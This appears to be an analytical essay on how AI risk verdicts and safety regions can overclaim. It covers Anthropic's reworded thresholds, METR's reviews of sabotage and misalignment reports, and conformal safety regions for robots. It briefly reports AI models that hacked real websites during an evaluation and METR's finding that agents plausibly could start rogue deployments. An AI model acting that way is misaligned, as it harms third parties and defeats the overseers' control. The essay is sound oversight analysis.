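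The distinction between a model and a pace could also affect what Anthropic has to do. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and several commitments depend on that term. For instance, Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has or will imminently have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The commitment applies until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But dramatic acceleration describes how fast a series of models improves, so it isn't obvious which model becomes "highly capable" when the company decides that its pace will double.

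Readers can easily misread "met" as "stop". Anthropic's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development activity, using AI to check the logs for problems, and having at least one outside party review its risk reports. It also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone. In the filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

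### Correct verdicts from weak evidence

METR has twice accepted a conclusion from Anthropic while rejecting much of the argument for it. In the first case, the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Much of the argument depended on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which the company would be reporting on by August.

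METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own later tests of the model and because no one had since publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal test suites and monitoring, even though Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions.

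The other verdict was the "low" rating for misalignment in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

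If the verdict was right, it may seem pedantic to complain about how Anthropic got there. But a verdict is informative only to the extent that the company would have published something else if the facts had been different. Suppose that nine out of ten models of this kind are in fact low-risk. A company rates 95% of the low-risk models as "low", but its methods are so insensitive that it also gives that rating to 80% of the others. The probability that a model rated "low" really is low-risk is then

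0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 91%

which is barely more than the 90% that readers could have assumed without reading anything. If better methods cut the 80% to 10%, the same word would raise the probability to 99%. The company is right about most models in both cases, much as someone who declares every trip by the delivery robot safe is right about 95% of them.

A model can be low-risk because its safeguards work or because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and readers can't tell which from a one-word rating. A stronger model behind the same working safeguards may be low-risk too, but a rating that depends on limited capability could no longer hold at the next release. Anthropic expected this, and wrote in its policy that the case for safety might at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and would need other kinds of evidence as the risk became harder to rule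 out.

thezvi's long commentary on the August report shows how much else went into that word. Anthropic's chain of claims about misalignment actually led to "very low", and the company published "low" to allow for its increased uncertainty. Its first claim was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that leaves no trace in what they write. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its later claims would fail if this one did. The rating also covers only harm that a model causes on purpose, so sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count.

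Some of the later claims assume that Anthropic would notice if a model misbehaved. thezvi doubts this, because Anthropic had run an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by similar trouble at OpenAI. These incidents count against one of the reasons for believing that the catastrophic risk was "low", though they don't show that it was higher.

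A low rating can also turn out later to have been wrong. The August report disclosed that the classifiers that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had a gap in coverage from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap affected 133 million chats by contractors. Anthropic hadn't noticed it, and ai.rud.is reports that the company retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Contractors are presumably less worrying than the general public, but for eleven months Anthropic had assessed that risk on the assumption that the classifiers covered these chats.

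### Moving a threshold by rewording it

A model can move from one side of a threshold to the other without changing, because the developer can reword the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop them. On 26 May 2026, the company changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. The new version covers a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

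A model might cut such a team's work from three years to one, but only if the team already has its specialist. That is surely significant help, but it doesn't replace the specialist, so the verdict changes from "crossed" to "not crossed" although no one has retested the model. The reverse can't happen on this point, because any model that could replace a world-leading specialist would also be a significant help.

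Anthropic said it made the change to track more closely the danger it was worried about, and the new wording has advantages. Two honest assessors could disagree indefinitely about the old term, "significantly". The new text also fixes the comparison to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Otherwise the threshold would rise as AI tools became ordinary, since each new model would add less to what people already had. thezvi accepts specialist knowledge as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route. For instance, a team that has the expertise but lacks time now falls outside the definition. The separate threshold for known weapons still uses "significantly help", though it concerns people with basic technical training.

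Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold for automated research. In February's version 3.0, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress itself. Under the wording of 8 July, AI doesn't cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, progress without AI tools might have fallen to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out. If AI tools restored the old pace, they would have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but this wouldn't count as a crossing.

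Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI at an increasing rate, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". If other obstacles keep cancelling out the help from AI, there may be no reason to expect a runaway, so it is sensible to distinguish the two. But a flat trend can also hide how dependent a company has become on its models, and under the July wording that dependence is no longer enough to cross the threshold.

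The change took effect a week before the date on which the August report assessed the company's models. It probably didn't decide the August verdict, which concerned an acceleration that Anthropic had already measured at just below two. But the timing illustrates why thezvi wants a much higher bar for rewriting thresholds, particularly when a company is close to one. The original idea was that developers would commit in advance to take certain actions if certain things happened. thezvi now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. thezvi also expects companies to take precautions over an obviously dangerous model even if it technically hasn't crossed a threshold. On that view, the published verdict is a poor guide to what the company will do in either case, although thezvi thinks Anthropic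 and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release.

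## Safety regions with error limits, and the rules extracted from them

Model cards, time horizons and verdicts can overclaim because nothing in the way people produce them prevents it. Engineers who map a safe region from test data can build in some protection by deliberately describing only part of the region. Such a description is called an *inner approximation*, and all its errors are underclaims. The delivery robot can climb eight degrees on dry pavement and three in rain, so "slopes of up to three degrees" is an inner approximation for both. It needlessly rules out a seven-degree hill in dry weather, but it also rules out the same hill in rain, when the robot can't climb it safely.

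Engineers can sometimes derive an inner approximation from physics. In *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues simulated 20 small robots crossing one another's paths, each keeping a safety margin around itself. A margin of 2 × 0.12 × (0.1 + τ + 0.5) metres rules out collisions. The robots' speed is 0.12 metres per second, and the bracket adds up their delays in seconds, where τ measures how slowly a robot changes its velocity. As τ increases from 0 to 1, this margin rises from 14.4 to 38.4 centimetres. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations with margins of at most 10 centimetres. The formula excludes all of them because it allows for a worst case that "happens very rarely if ever", but more than half had no collisions.

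For most AI systems nobody has even an overcautious formula, so engineers must estimate the boundary from test cases and stay inside it. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) does this for sets of permitted decisions. It finds the lowest level of caution that would have excluded every unsafe decision in each past case, then applies a level near the highest of these to new cases. The resulting set is at least as large as the one produced by predicting a range of outcomes and permitting only decisions that are safe under all of them.

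A boundary estimated from data can be wrong, so these regions are conservative only up to a stated error rate. The denominator of that rate matters a great deal.

### What 700 trips without a failure show

In the earlier example of 1,000 delivery trips, Rule B called 700 trips safe and was right about all of them. Suppose an engineer tries the rule on 1,000 fresh trips and gets the same result. If the true failure rate among trips the rule calls safe is p, and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 700 is (1 − p)^700. Setting this to 5% gives

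p = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) ≈ 0.0043

So even with the perfect record, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.43%, or one trip in 234, at 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of trips gives nearly the same answer.) Getting the limit down to 0.1% would take 2,995 trips without a failure.

The trips have to be new, because an engineer can always adjust a rule until it fits the old ones. They also have to be independent. Seven hundred trips along the same ten streets in one dry month provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trips.

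The same record supports three different limits, depending on what the engineer divides by.

| Question | Cases without an error | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all trips, how many are unsafe but called safe? | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Out of trips called safe, how many are unsafe? | 700 | 0.43% |
| Out of unsafe trips, how many are called safe? | 50 | 5.8% |

A shop manager deciding whether to send the robot wants the answer to the second question. The main robotics studies on this subject prove a limit for the first question and report results for the third.

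### Setting the boundary by ranking the unsafe cases

A region that has to exclude every unsafe test case may end up tiny, since one freak accident in easy conditions can push the boundary a long way in. *Probabilistic scaling*, the method of Carlevaro and colleagues, allows a few unsafe cases inside and controls how many:

1. Train a classifier that gives each case a score, negative for "safe" and positive for "unsafe".
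2. Add an adjustable offset to every score. Raising the offset tips borderline cases over to "unsafe", so the region shrinks.
3. Collect *calibration cases*, which played no part in the training, and record which are unsafe.
4. For each unsafe calibration case, find the offset that would put it exactly on the boundary. A large value means the classifier was confident that the case was safe.
5. Rank these values from largest to smallest and use the r-th as the offset. At most r − 1 unsafe calibration cases are then left inside the region.

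The number r depends on the limit ε, the number of calibration cases n, and the accepted chance δ of ending up with a region that breaks the limit. If the true rate of cases that are unsafe and inside were ε, the chance of finding at most r − 1 of them in the calibration set would be

B(r − 1; n, ε) = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. If r is small enough to keep this at or below δ, then with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

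P(unsafe and inside the region) ≤ ε

When r is 1, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the calculation for a record without failures.

Suppose the engineer calibrates on 1,000 delivery trips, of which 50 are unsafe, and wants 95% confidence.

| Limit (ε) | Unsafe trips that may stay inside, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 5% | 38 |
| 2% | 12 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 0.3% | 0 |

Only 5% of all trips here are unsafe, so even a rule that calls every trip safe meets the 10% limit. Whoever sets the limit has to know how common unsafe cases are.

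Carlevaro and colleagues' shortcut is to use a number of calibration cases, n, of at least (7.47/ε) × ln(1/δ) and set r to half of εn, rounded up. For a limit (ε) of 10% and a one-in-a-million chance (δ) of breaking it, this requires 1,032 cases, and a limit of 1% requires 10,320. The shortcut is conservative, because it leaves only about half as many unsafe cases inside the region as the limit permits. Narteni and colleagues used 5,000 calibration runs and an r of 250, although an r of about 400 would have met the condition. Engineers who calibrate several classifiers and keep the best one have to divide δ by the number they tried, since each has its own chance of passing by luck.

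The theorem limits the first of the three rates, the share of all cases that are both unsafe and inside the region. Carlevaro and colleagues describe it in words as the second rate, the chance that a case inside the region is unsafe, and Toscano-Duran and colleagues write it that way in symbols. The two rates can differ greatly. If a region contains 20% of all cases and the theorem's limit is 10%, up to half of the cases inside could be unsafe.

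Carlevaro and colleagues may also have mixed up the two rates in their results. They tested their method on simulated convoys of vehicles in which the leader brakes suddenly. With a limit of 10%, they report collision rates of 9% to 16% for one type of classifier. The theorem makes rates as high as 16% almost impossible with the number of calibration cases they used, so the reported figures may be shares of the cases inside the region, not of all cases.

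*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to limit the second rate directly. A gate decides which inputs a readable surrogate may handle. The method sets the gate's cut-off so that, with stated confidence, the violation rate among the inputs the gate lets through stays below a limit.

### Conformal safety regions

*Conformal prediction* is an older technique that gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification*, use it to build regions. For every calibration case, safe or unsafe, they measure how badly the true label fits the classifier's score. They then set a cut-off so that slightly more than a fraction 1 − ε of these values fall within it. For a new case, they keep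 every label whose value is within the cut-off, so the set may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither.

The *conformal safety region* consists of the cases for which the method keeps only the label "safe". An unsafe case can fall inside the region only if the method has dropped its true label, which happens for at most a share ε of cases. The share of cases that are both unsafe and inside the region therefore has the same limit as in probabilistic scaling, but the guarantee is weaker.

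Probabilistic scaling gives a stated confidence that the particular region the engineer has built meets the error limit. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 30 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, standard theory implies that about 41% of calibration sets produce an error rate above 10%, and about 4% produce one above 20%. Other sets produce rates below the limit, which brings the average down. With the same 30 cases, probabilistic scaling at 95% confidence would allow no unsafe calibration case inside the region. As the calibration set grows, error rates exceed the limit by less, so the difference between the two guarantees matters most when data are scarce.

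A conformal limit also applies to errors on safe and unsafe cases combined. Carlevaro and colleagues' 2024 paper applies the method to 10,000 records of network traffic, some of which contained a hidden channel. Average error stayed within the limit for all three classifiers, but for two of them the errors fell more heavily on one class. Meeting the limit is also weak evidence that a region is useful, because a method can meet it by answering "both" most of the time. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) makes the more general point that rules with the same coverage guarantee can differ in how often they commit to an answer, hedge or abstain.

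*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on unsafe cases alone, which limits the third rate. A person watches a robot and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe. The method marks a warning zone around the states in which the person stopped the robot, large enough to catch a chosen share of future failures. In one simulation, a drone flew among obstacles that its planning software didn't know about, and 52% of flights crashed. The researchers built a warning zone from 25 crashes with a permitted miss rate of 20%, so the limit on unwarned crashes was 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10% of all flights. None of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision, though that result is still compatible with a crash rate of 5.8%.

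The method works with very few examples, but with 25 crashes it can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 3.8%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same kind of calibration for early warnings on test flights.

### Twenty robots at a crossing

Toscano-Duran and colleagues started from the same simulator as Narteni and colleagues. They ran 10,000 simulations, each with 20 robots about 8 centimetres across. Half the robots shuttled between left and right and half between top and bottom, so they all had to cross the middle. A run lasted 200 simulated seconds and counted as safe if no robots collided.

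They described each run in two ways. The first used three settings that control how the robots behave:

- the safety margin, from 0 to 10 centimetres;
- the time a robot allows itself to stop before a possible collision, from 0 to 1 second;
- τ, the time it takes to adjust its velocity, also from 0 to 1 second.

The second used *topological features*, which summarise how the robots spread out. To compute them, the researchers grow a circle around every robot. As the circles touch, the robots join into groups, until only one group remains. The researchers record the circle size at each merger, divide each size by the total to get shares p, and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. For sizes of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 the entropy is 1.25, and for five equal sizes it is 1.61. Entropy is therefore higher when the robots are evenly spaced than when they are clustered. The classifier received the entropy's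 mean, median and two measures of spread over the run. Low entropy tended to go with collisions and high entropy with deadlocks, in which robots block one another.

For each description, the researchers trained a classifier and turned it into a region using probabilistic scaling with an error limit of 0.1. They then ran Anchors, which finds an if-then rule around a single case, on accepted cases near the region's edge. They joined the resulting rules with "or" to get a readable version of the region.

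| Description of a run | Unsafe runs admitted | Safe runs admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour settings: classifier before scaling | 27.3% | 82.8% |
| Behaviour settings: region | 9.9% | 67.9% |
| Behaviour settings: five rules | 29% | 73% |
| Topological features: classifier before scaling | 25% | 91.6% |
| Topological features: region | 11.9% | 74.3% |
| Topological features: two rules | 9% | 69% |

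With the behaviour settings, scaling cut the share of unsafe runs admitted from 27.3% to 9.9%, but turning the region into five rules reversed the whole reduction. The researchers had also learned eight rules directly from the data, without error control. Those eight admitted 27.5% of unsafe runs and 92% of safe ones, which was fewer unsafe runs and more safe runs than the five rules admitted. People who used the five rules would therefore have been better off with the eight, even though the five came from a region with a guarantee.

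With the topological features, the rules did slightly better than the region at keeping out unsafe runs. They are also very short, accepting a run if its mean or median entropy is above 2.68. But as Toscano-Duran and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can calculate a run's entropy until it is over. An operator can set a safety margin in advance but not the entropy, so for now the better rules are less useful for deciding what to do.

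The result was also sensitive to small changes in the rules. Using a conformal region instead gave nearly the same rules, with cut-offs of 2.66 for the mean and 2.65 for the median, but these admitted 26% of the unsafe runs along with all of the safe ones. For deadlocks, the region from probabilistic scaling admitted 7.3% of the bad runs, while the two rules drawn from it admitted 21%. Combining the rules for collisions and deadlocks gives a recommendation to keep entropy between about 2.68 and 2.75, but the paper reports no error rate for it.

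### What the study's "error" measures

Toscano-Duran and colleagues use "error" to mean the share of unsafe runs that are admitted. The limit of 0.1 applies to the share of all runs that are both unsafe and admitted, so comparing the error with it doesn't show that 9.9% passes and 11.9% fails. The accuracy figures imply that about 45% of runs were unsafe in the data for the behaviour settings and about 40% in the data for the topological features, which is enough to work out the other two rates.

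| | Unsafe and admitted, out of all runs (limit 10%) | Unsafe, out of admitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour settings: region | 4.5% | 11% |
| Behaviour settings: five rules | 13% | 25% |
| Topological features: region | 4.8% | 10% |
| Topological features: two rules | 3.6% | 8% |

Both regions are at roughly half the limit, which is the target of the shortcut for choosing r. The five rules exceed the limit, and about a quarter of the runs classified as safe under them end in a collision.

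### Why joining rules with "or" widens the region

When rules are joined with "or", a run is accepted if it satisfies any one of them, so each extra rule can add unsafe runs but can't remove any. The table below shows this effect for Narteni and colleagues, who extracted four rules from their region and combined the best two. Its last row follows from the other three, because the share of runs that satisfies both rules equals the sum of the separate shares minus the share that satisfies either.

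| Rule | Unsafe runs admitted | Safe runs admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin above 7 cm | 8.6% | 49% |
| τ of at most 0.25 seconds | 13% | 36% |
| Either | 21% | 70% |
| Both | about 1% | about 15% |

The region itself admitted 7% of unsafe runs and 84% of safe ones, so the "either" version admitted more unsafe runs and fewer safe ones. The two rules let in mostly different unsafe runs, so their combined error was nearly the sum of their separate errors. Replacing "or" with "and" would have made the description far more conservative but excluded most of the safe runs.

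Each rule also applies beyond the place where Anchors found it. The region's curved boundary depends on all three settings, so a robot that reacts slowly needs a wider margin. The rule about τ does not restrict the margin, so it includes a quick robot that leaves no space around itself.

Rules with several conditions avoid some of this. One rule that Narteni and colleagues learned directly from the data requires a safety margin above 7 centimetres and a stopping time above 0.37 seconds. It included only 1.8% of unsafe runs and 35% of safe ones.

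Even the printed form of a rule can differ from what the researchers tested. The 2025 paper lists the five rules for the behaviour settings as a stopping time above 0.75, a margin above 0.08, and τ of at most 0.25, 0.5 or 0.76. The simulations drew the settings evenly from their ranges, so these rules joined with "or" would admit about 86% of all runs. The published scores imply that the rules admitted only about 53%. The scores therefore probably belong to some other combination, in which case an engineer who copied the printed rules into a manual would be using untested rules.

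### Testing the rules themselves

The guarantee from probabilistic scaling applies to the region, and it applies to a rule extracted from the region only if the rule lies entirely inside it. The topological rules nearly met this condition. In testing, they accepted 79% of the runs that the region accepted and 0%, to the nearest percentage point, of the runs that it rejected. But the five rules for the behaviour settings accepted 36% of the runs that the region rejected.

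If the extracted rules admit only cases inside the original safety region, they preserve its limit on the share of all cases that are both unsafe and admitted. The share of admitted cases that are unsafe can still rise, because the smaller region could keep most of the unsafe cases and lose most of the safe ones.

If a rule extends outside the region, someone has to test it again on cases that weren't used to choose it. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of all runs are both unsafe and admitted, a test of 1,000 new runs could include at most about 84 such runs. The five rules would be expected to produce about 130.

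It may be better to calibrate the rule instead of the classifier behind it. "The safety margin is above c" is itself an adjustable classifier, with c as its offset. An engineer could rank the unsafe calibration runs by their safety margins and set c to the r-th largest, as in probabilistic scaling. A rule with several conditions would need a single parameter that tightens them all together. The region would probably be smaller than a curved one, but the guarantee would apply to the rule people read.

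### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only cases like those in the calibration set. Carlevaro and colleagues point out that the calibration cases must come from the conditions for which people want the guarantee, though they don't have to resemble the training data. The robots at the crossing were simulated, perceived one another perfectly and always numbered 20, so the results don't cover 40 robots, a faulty sensor or a child running between them. People may also behave differently once they get used to a robot, which would make the old calibration cases unrepresentative even if the robot stayed the same.

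The guarantee is an average over settings drawn at random in the simulations, but an operator picks one combination and keeps it for months. If that combination lies in a bad part of the region, most of its runs could end in collisions while the average stays within the limit.

An average can also hide a whole class of errors. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that watches gallbladder operations. Before placing the first clip, surgeons should expose the anatomy well enough to avoid cutting the bile duct. The software either confirms that they have or prompts them to check. Three experts rated each video, and Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if two experts judged the view insufficient and one judged it sufficient.

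Standard conformal calibration was supposed to limit false confirmations to 10% of the insufficient videos on average. On the 300 test videos, it falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. An independent check would be most useful on disputed videos, because a surgeon could easily make the same mistake.

Better software wouldn't necessarily help. In the training data, 27% of insufficient videos were disputed. If the average false-confirmation rate is 10% and the rate for undisputed videos is 6%, the rate for disputed ones must be 21%. Suppose an improved model halves the rate for undisputed videos to 3%, and its developers loosen the threshold until the average is back at 10%. The rate for disputed videos then rises to 29%.

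Xiang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a threshold that kept the error within 10% for each group separately, with 90% confidence on the calibration data. The groups included disputed videos, equipment makers and countries. The new threshold falsely confirmed only 2 of the 39 disputed videos, though that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. It also reduced the share of good videos confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. About half of all confirmations were still wrong, because insufficient videos outnumbered sufficient ones by 238 to 62.

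That is a common result of a strict limit, and it can make a region useless. Carlevaro and colleagues warn that a badly chosen classifier leads to a very small region, even though the guarantee is valid. Narteni and colleagues add that the region can be empty. Setting separate limits for separate groups makes this more likely, since each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. At 90% confidence and an error limit of 10%, the minimum is 22 cases with no errors. Another collection of surgical videos had only 20 disputed cases for calibration, so software calibrated on it in this way would never confirm anything.

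## Writing summaries that err toward caution

Engineers can put a stated limit on the errors of a calibrated region, but not on those of a model card or a verdict, because there are no past catastrophes to calibrate on. Developers can still decide in advance which way a summary should err when the evidence is insufficient. They can use several practices to do this, though none comes with a guarantee.

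### Warning levels below the dangerous one

A developer can set an early-warning level low enough to leave time to act after a model reaches it. The margin has to cover measurement error, progress between tests, and the time needed to build safeguards.

Suppose a score of 100 on some test would be dangerous. A developer's models gain 4 points a month, and a measured score may be 5 points too low. The developer tests its models every three months and needs two months to build safeguards, so if a model scores just under the warning level, its successors can gain 20 points before safeguards are ready. Adding 5 points for measurement error puts the warning level 25 points below the dangerous score, at 75.

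Google DeepMind's alert thresholds err toward caution. Companies have also given early warnings as forecasts. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need its stronger protections but warned that models in the near future might. OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology.

The margin will be too small if models improve faster than assumed. If the rate in the example doubles to 8 points a month, a model that scores just under 75 may really be at 80, and its successors can reach 100 in two and a half months, before the next test. The warning level would have to drop to 55. This is a practical problem for Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a plan to repeat the exercise every three to six months. METR estimates that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025.

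### Treating a threshold as reached when nobody can rule it out

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet determined was "sufficiently far below" one. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 and released it with those safeguards.

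The protections included classifiers that check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so a model's weights, which are large, would take a long time to copy out. Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The company also wanted practice using them before a model definitely needed them.

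Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and act on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI then made the same decision for GPT-5.

If a cautious classification is wrong, the error is an underclaim, and the result is normally an unnecessary safeguard. But the safeguard protects people only if it is running. Although Anthropic had classified the model cautiously, The Next Web reported a gap in its classifiers that left contractor chats unprotected from the start.

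Readers can also mistake the precaution for a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, which OpenAI had not established. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, understood the label and, in *Risky Business*, praised OpenAI for using it without definitive evidence. Developers could prevent most of this confusion by publishing two entries, one for what they found and one for how they are treating the model.

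### Publishing the estimate and its range

A verdict of "not crossed" depends on the highest ability still consistent with the evidence, but tests tend to establish only a minimum. OpenAI warned in the ChatGPT agent card that its evaluations give a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out abilities its testers never saw.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do many hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as taking a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR didn't think this made the model dangerous, partly because the method was so impractical, but the example shows that a model's observed limit can be well below what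 it could do with more support.

A published range can also be too narrow. OpenAI calculated its 95% intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and it cautioned that this can understate the uncertainty when there are few problems. If a model fails every attempt at ten problems, every resample gives a score of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yet if the ten are a random sample of similar problems, the model might be able to solve up to 26% of the rest (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at 95% confidence).

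The uncertainty interval for METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration has a similar limitation. Brinsa notes that the interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and the estimate fell outside that range when METR added other companies' models. A developer that publishes a range should therefore state which uncertainties it covers.

### Naming what was tested and when the result lapses

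The same model can get different scores with different tools. OpenAI's older model o3 scored better for factual accuracy in the ChatGPT agent card than in o3's own card, because this time it could browse the web. Browsing can also inflate a score if the model finds the test's answers online. That error is on the side of caution when the test measures dangerous knowledge, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but on a test of usefulness it overstates the model's ability. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know whether the model could browse.

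Dates matter because careful assessments take time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose completeness over speed in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They published in October but described the risks as of that summer, focusing on Opus 4, which was Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the dates of its assessment, 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months, so anyone who quotes the conclusion without its dates will soon be overstating how safe such agents are.

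With an expiry condition, readers know when to stop relying on a result. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 listed the claims that had to remain true for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since such a company might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic and give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

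That condition also shows the weakness of the practice, because outsiders may not be able to tell when a competitor starts using Claude at scale, and Anthropic has little incentive to announce that its own verdict has lapsed. A fixed date is cruder, but anyone can check whether it has passed. It makes sense to use both, because a model can change long before the date arrives.

### An invented verdict, rewritten

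Suppose a company tests a model on 100 laboratory-planning tasks, and its threshold is success on 40% of such tasks. The model completes 31. The company publishes this verdict:

> The model is below the threshold.

With the estimate and its range, it becomes:

> We estimate that the model can complete 31% of the tasks in our test, with a 95% interval of 23% to 41%. Our threshold is 40%.

The original verdict was the company's best guess, but readers can now see that the threshold is just inside the range. A second revision adds the scope, the date and a time limit:

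> From 2 to 13 March 2026, we tested version 2 of the model with web browsing on and safety filters off. It completed 31% of 100 laboratory-planning tasks (95% interval 23% to 41%), so we cannot rule out that it has reached our 40% threshold. We will treat it as having reached the threshold until we retest it. We will do that by 13 June, or sooner if we retrain it or give it new tools.

| Addition | Mistake it prevents |
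|---|---|
| 31% | Imagining that the model is nowhere near the threshold |
| 23% to 41% | Taking a best guess for proof |
| Threshold of 40% | Missing a later change to the threshold |
| Version, browsing and filters | Applying the result to a different setup |
| Laboratory-planning tasks | Assuming that the model is equally limited at other work |
| "Treat it as having done so" | Confusing a precaution with a finding |
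| Test dates and retest conditions | Relying on the result after the model has changed |

The verdict has grown from 6 words to 74, and it still has gaps. The interval covers only chance variation in which tasks the company chose. If more training would raise the model's score to 50%, readers couldn't tell from the new version.

### Checking a summary against the withheld record

Readers can't tell whether a range is reported honestly if the evidence behind it is secret. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some evidence is withheld because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give evaluators such as METR deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

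A *redaction statement* tells the public how much the withheld material mattered. In its 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and their *materiality* (whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report). Judgments on these points have changed a lot since then.

| METR's work | What companies withheld | How much it mattered to METR's conclusions |
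|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 sabotage review, October 2025 | Small technical passages | Only the estimates of training scale and details of differences between models were material |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Five passages | No large influence |
| Report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Various non-public details | Not important unless METR noted otherwise |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A great deal |

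Readers can reasonably judge most of the Opus 4.6 report's argument from the public text, but they can't do the same for the November assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps in the evidence are. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

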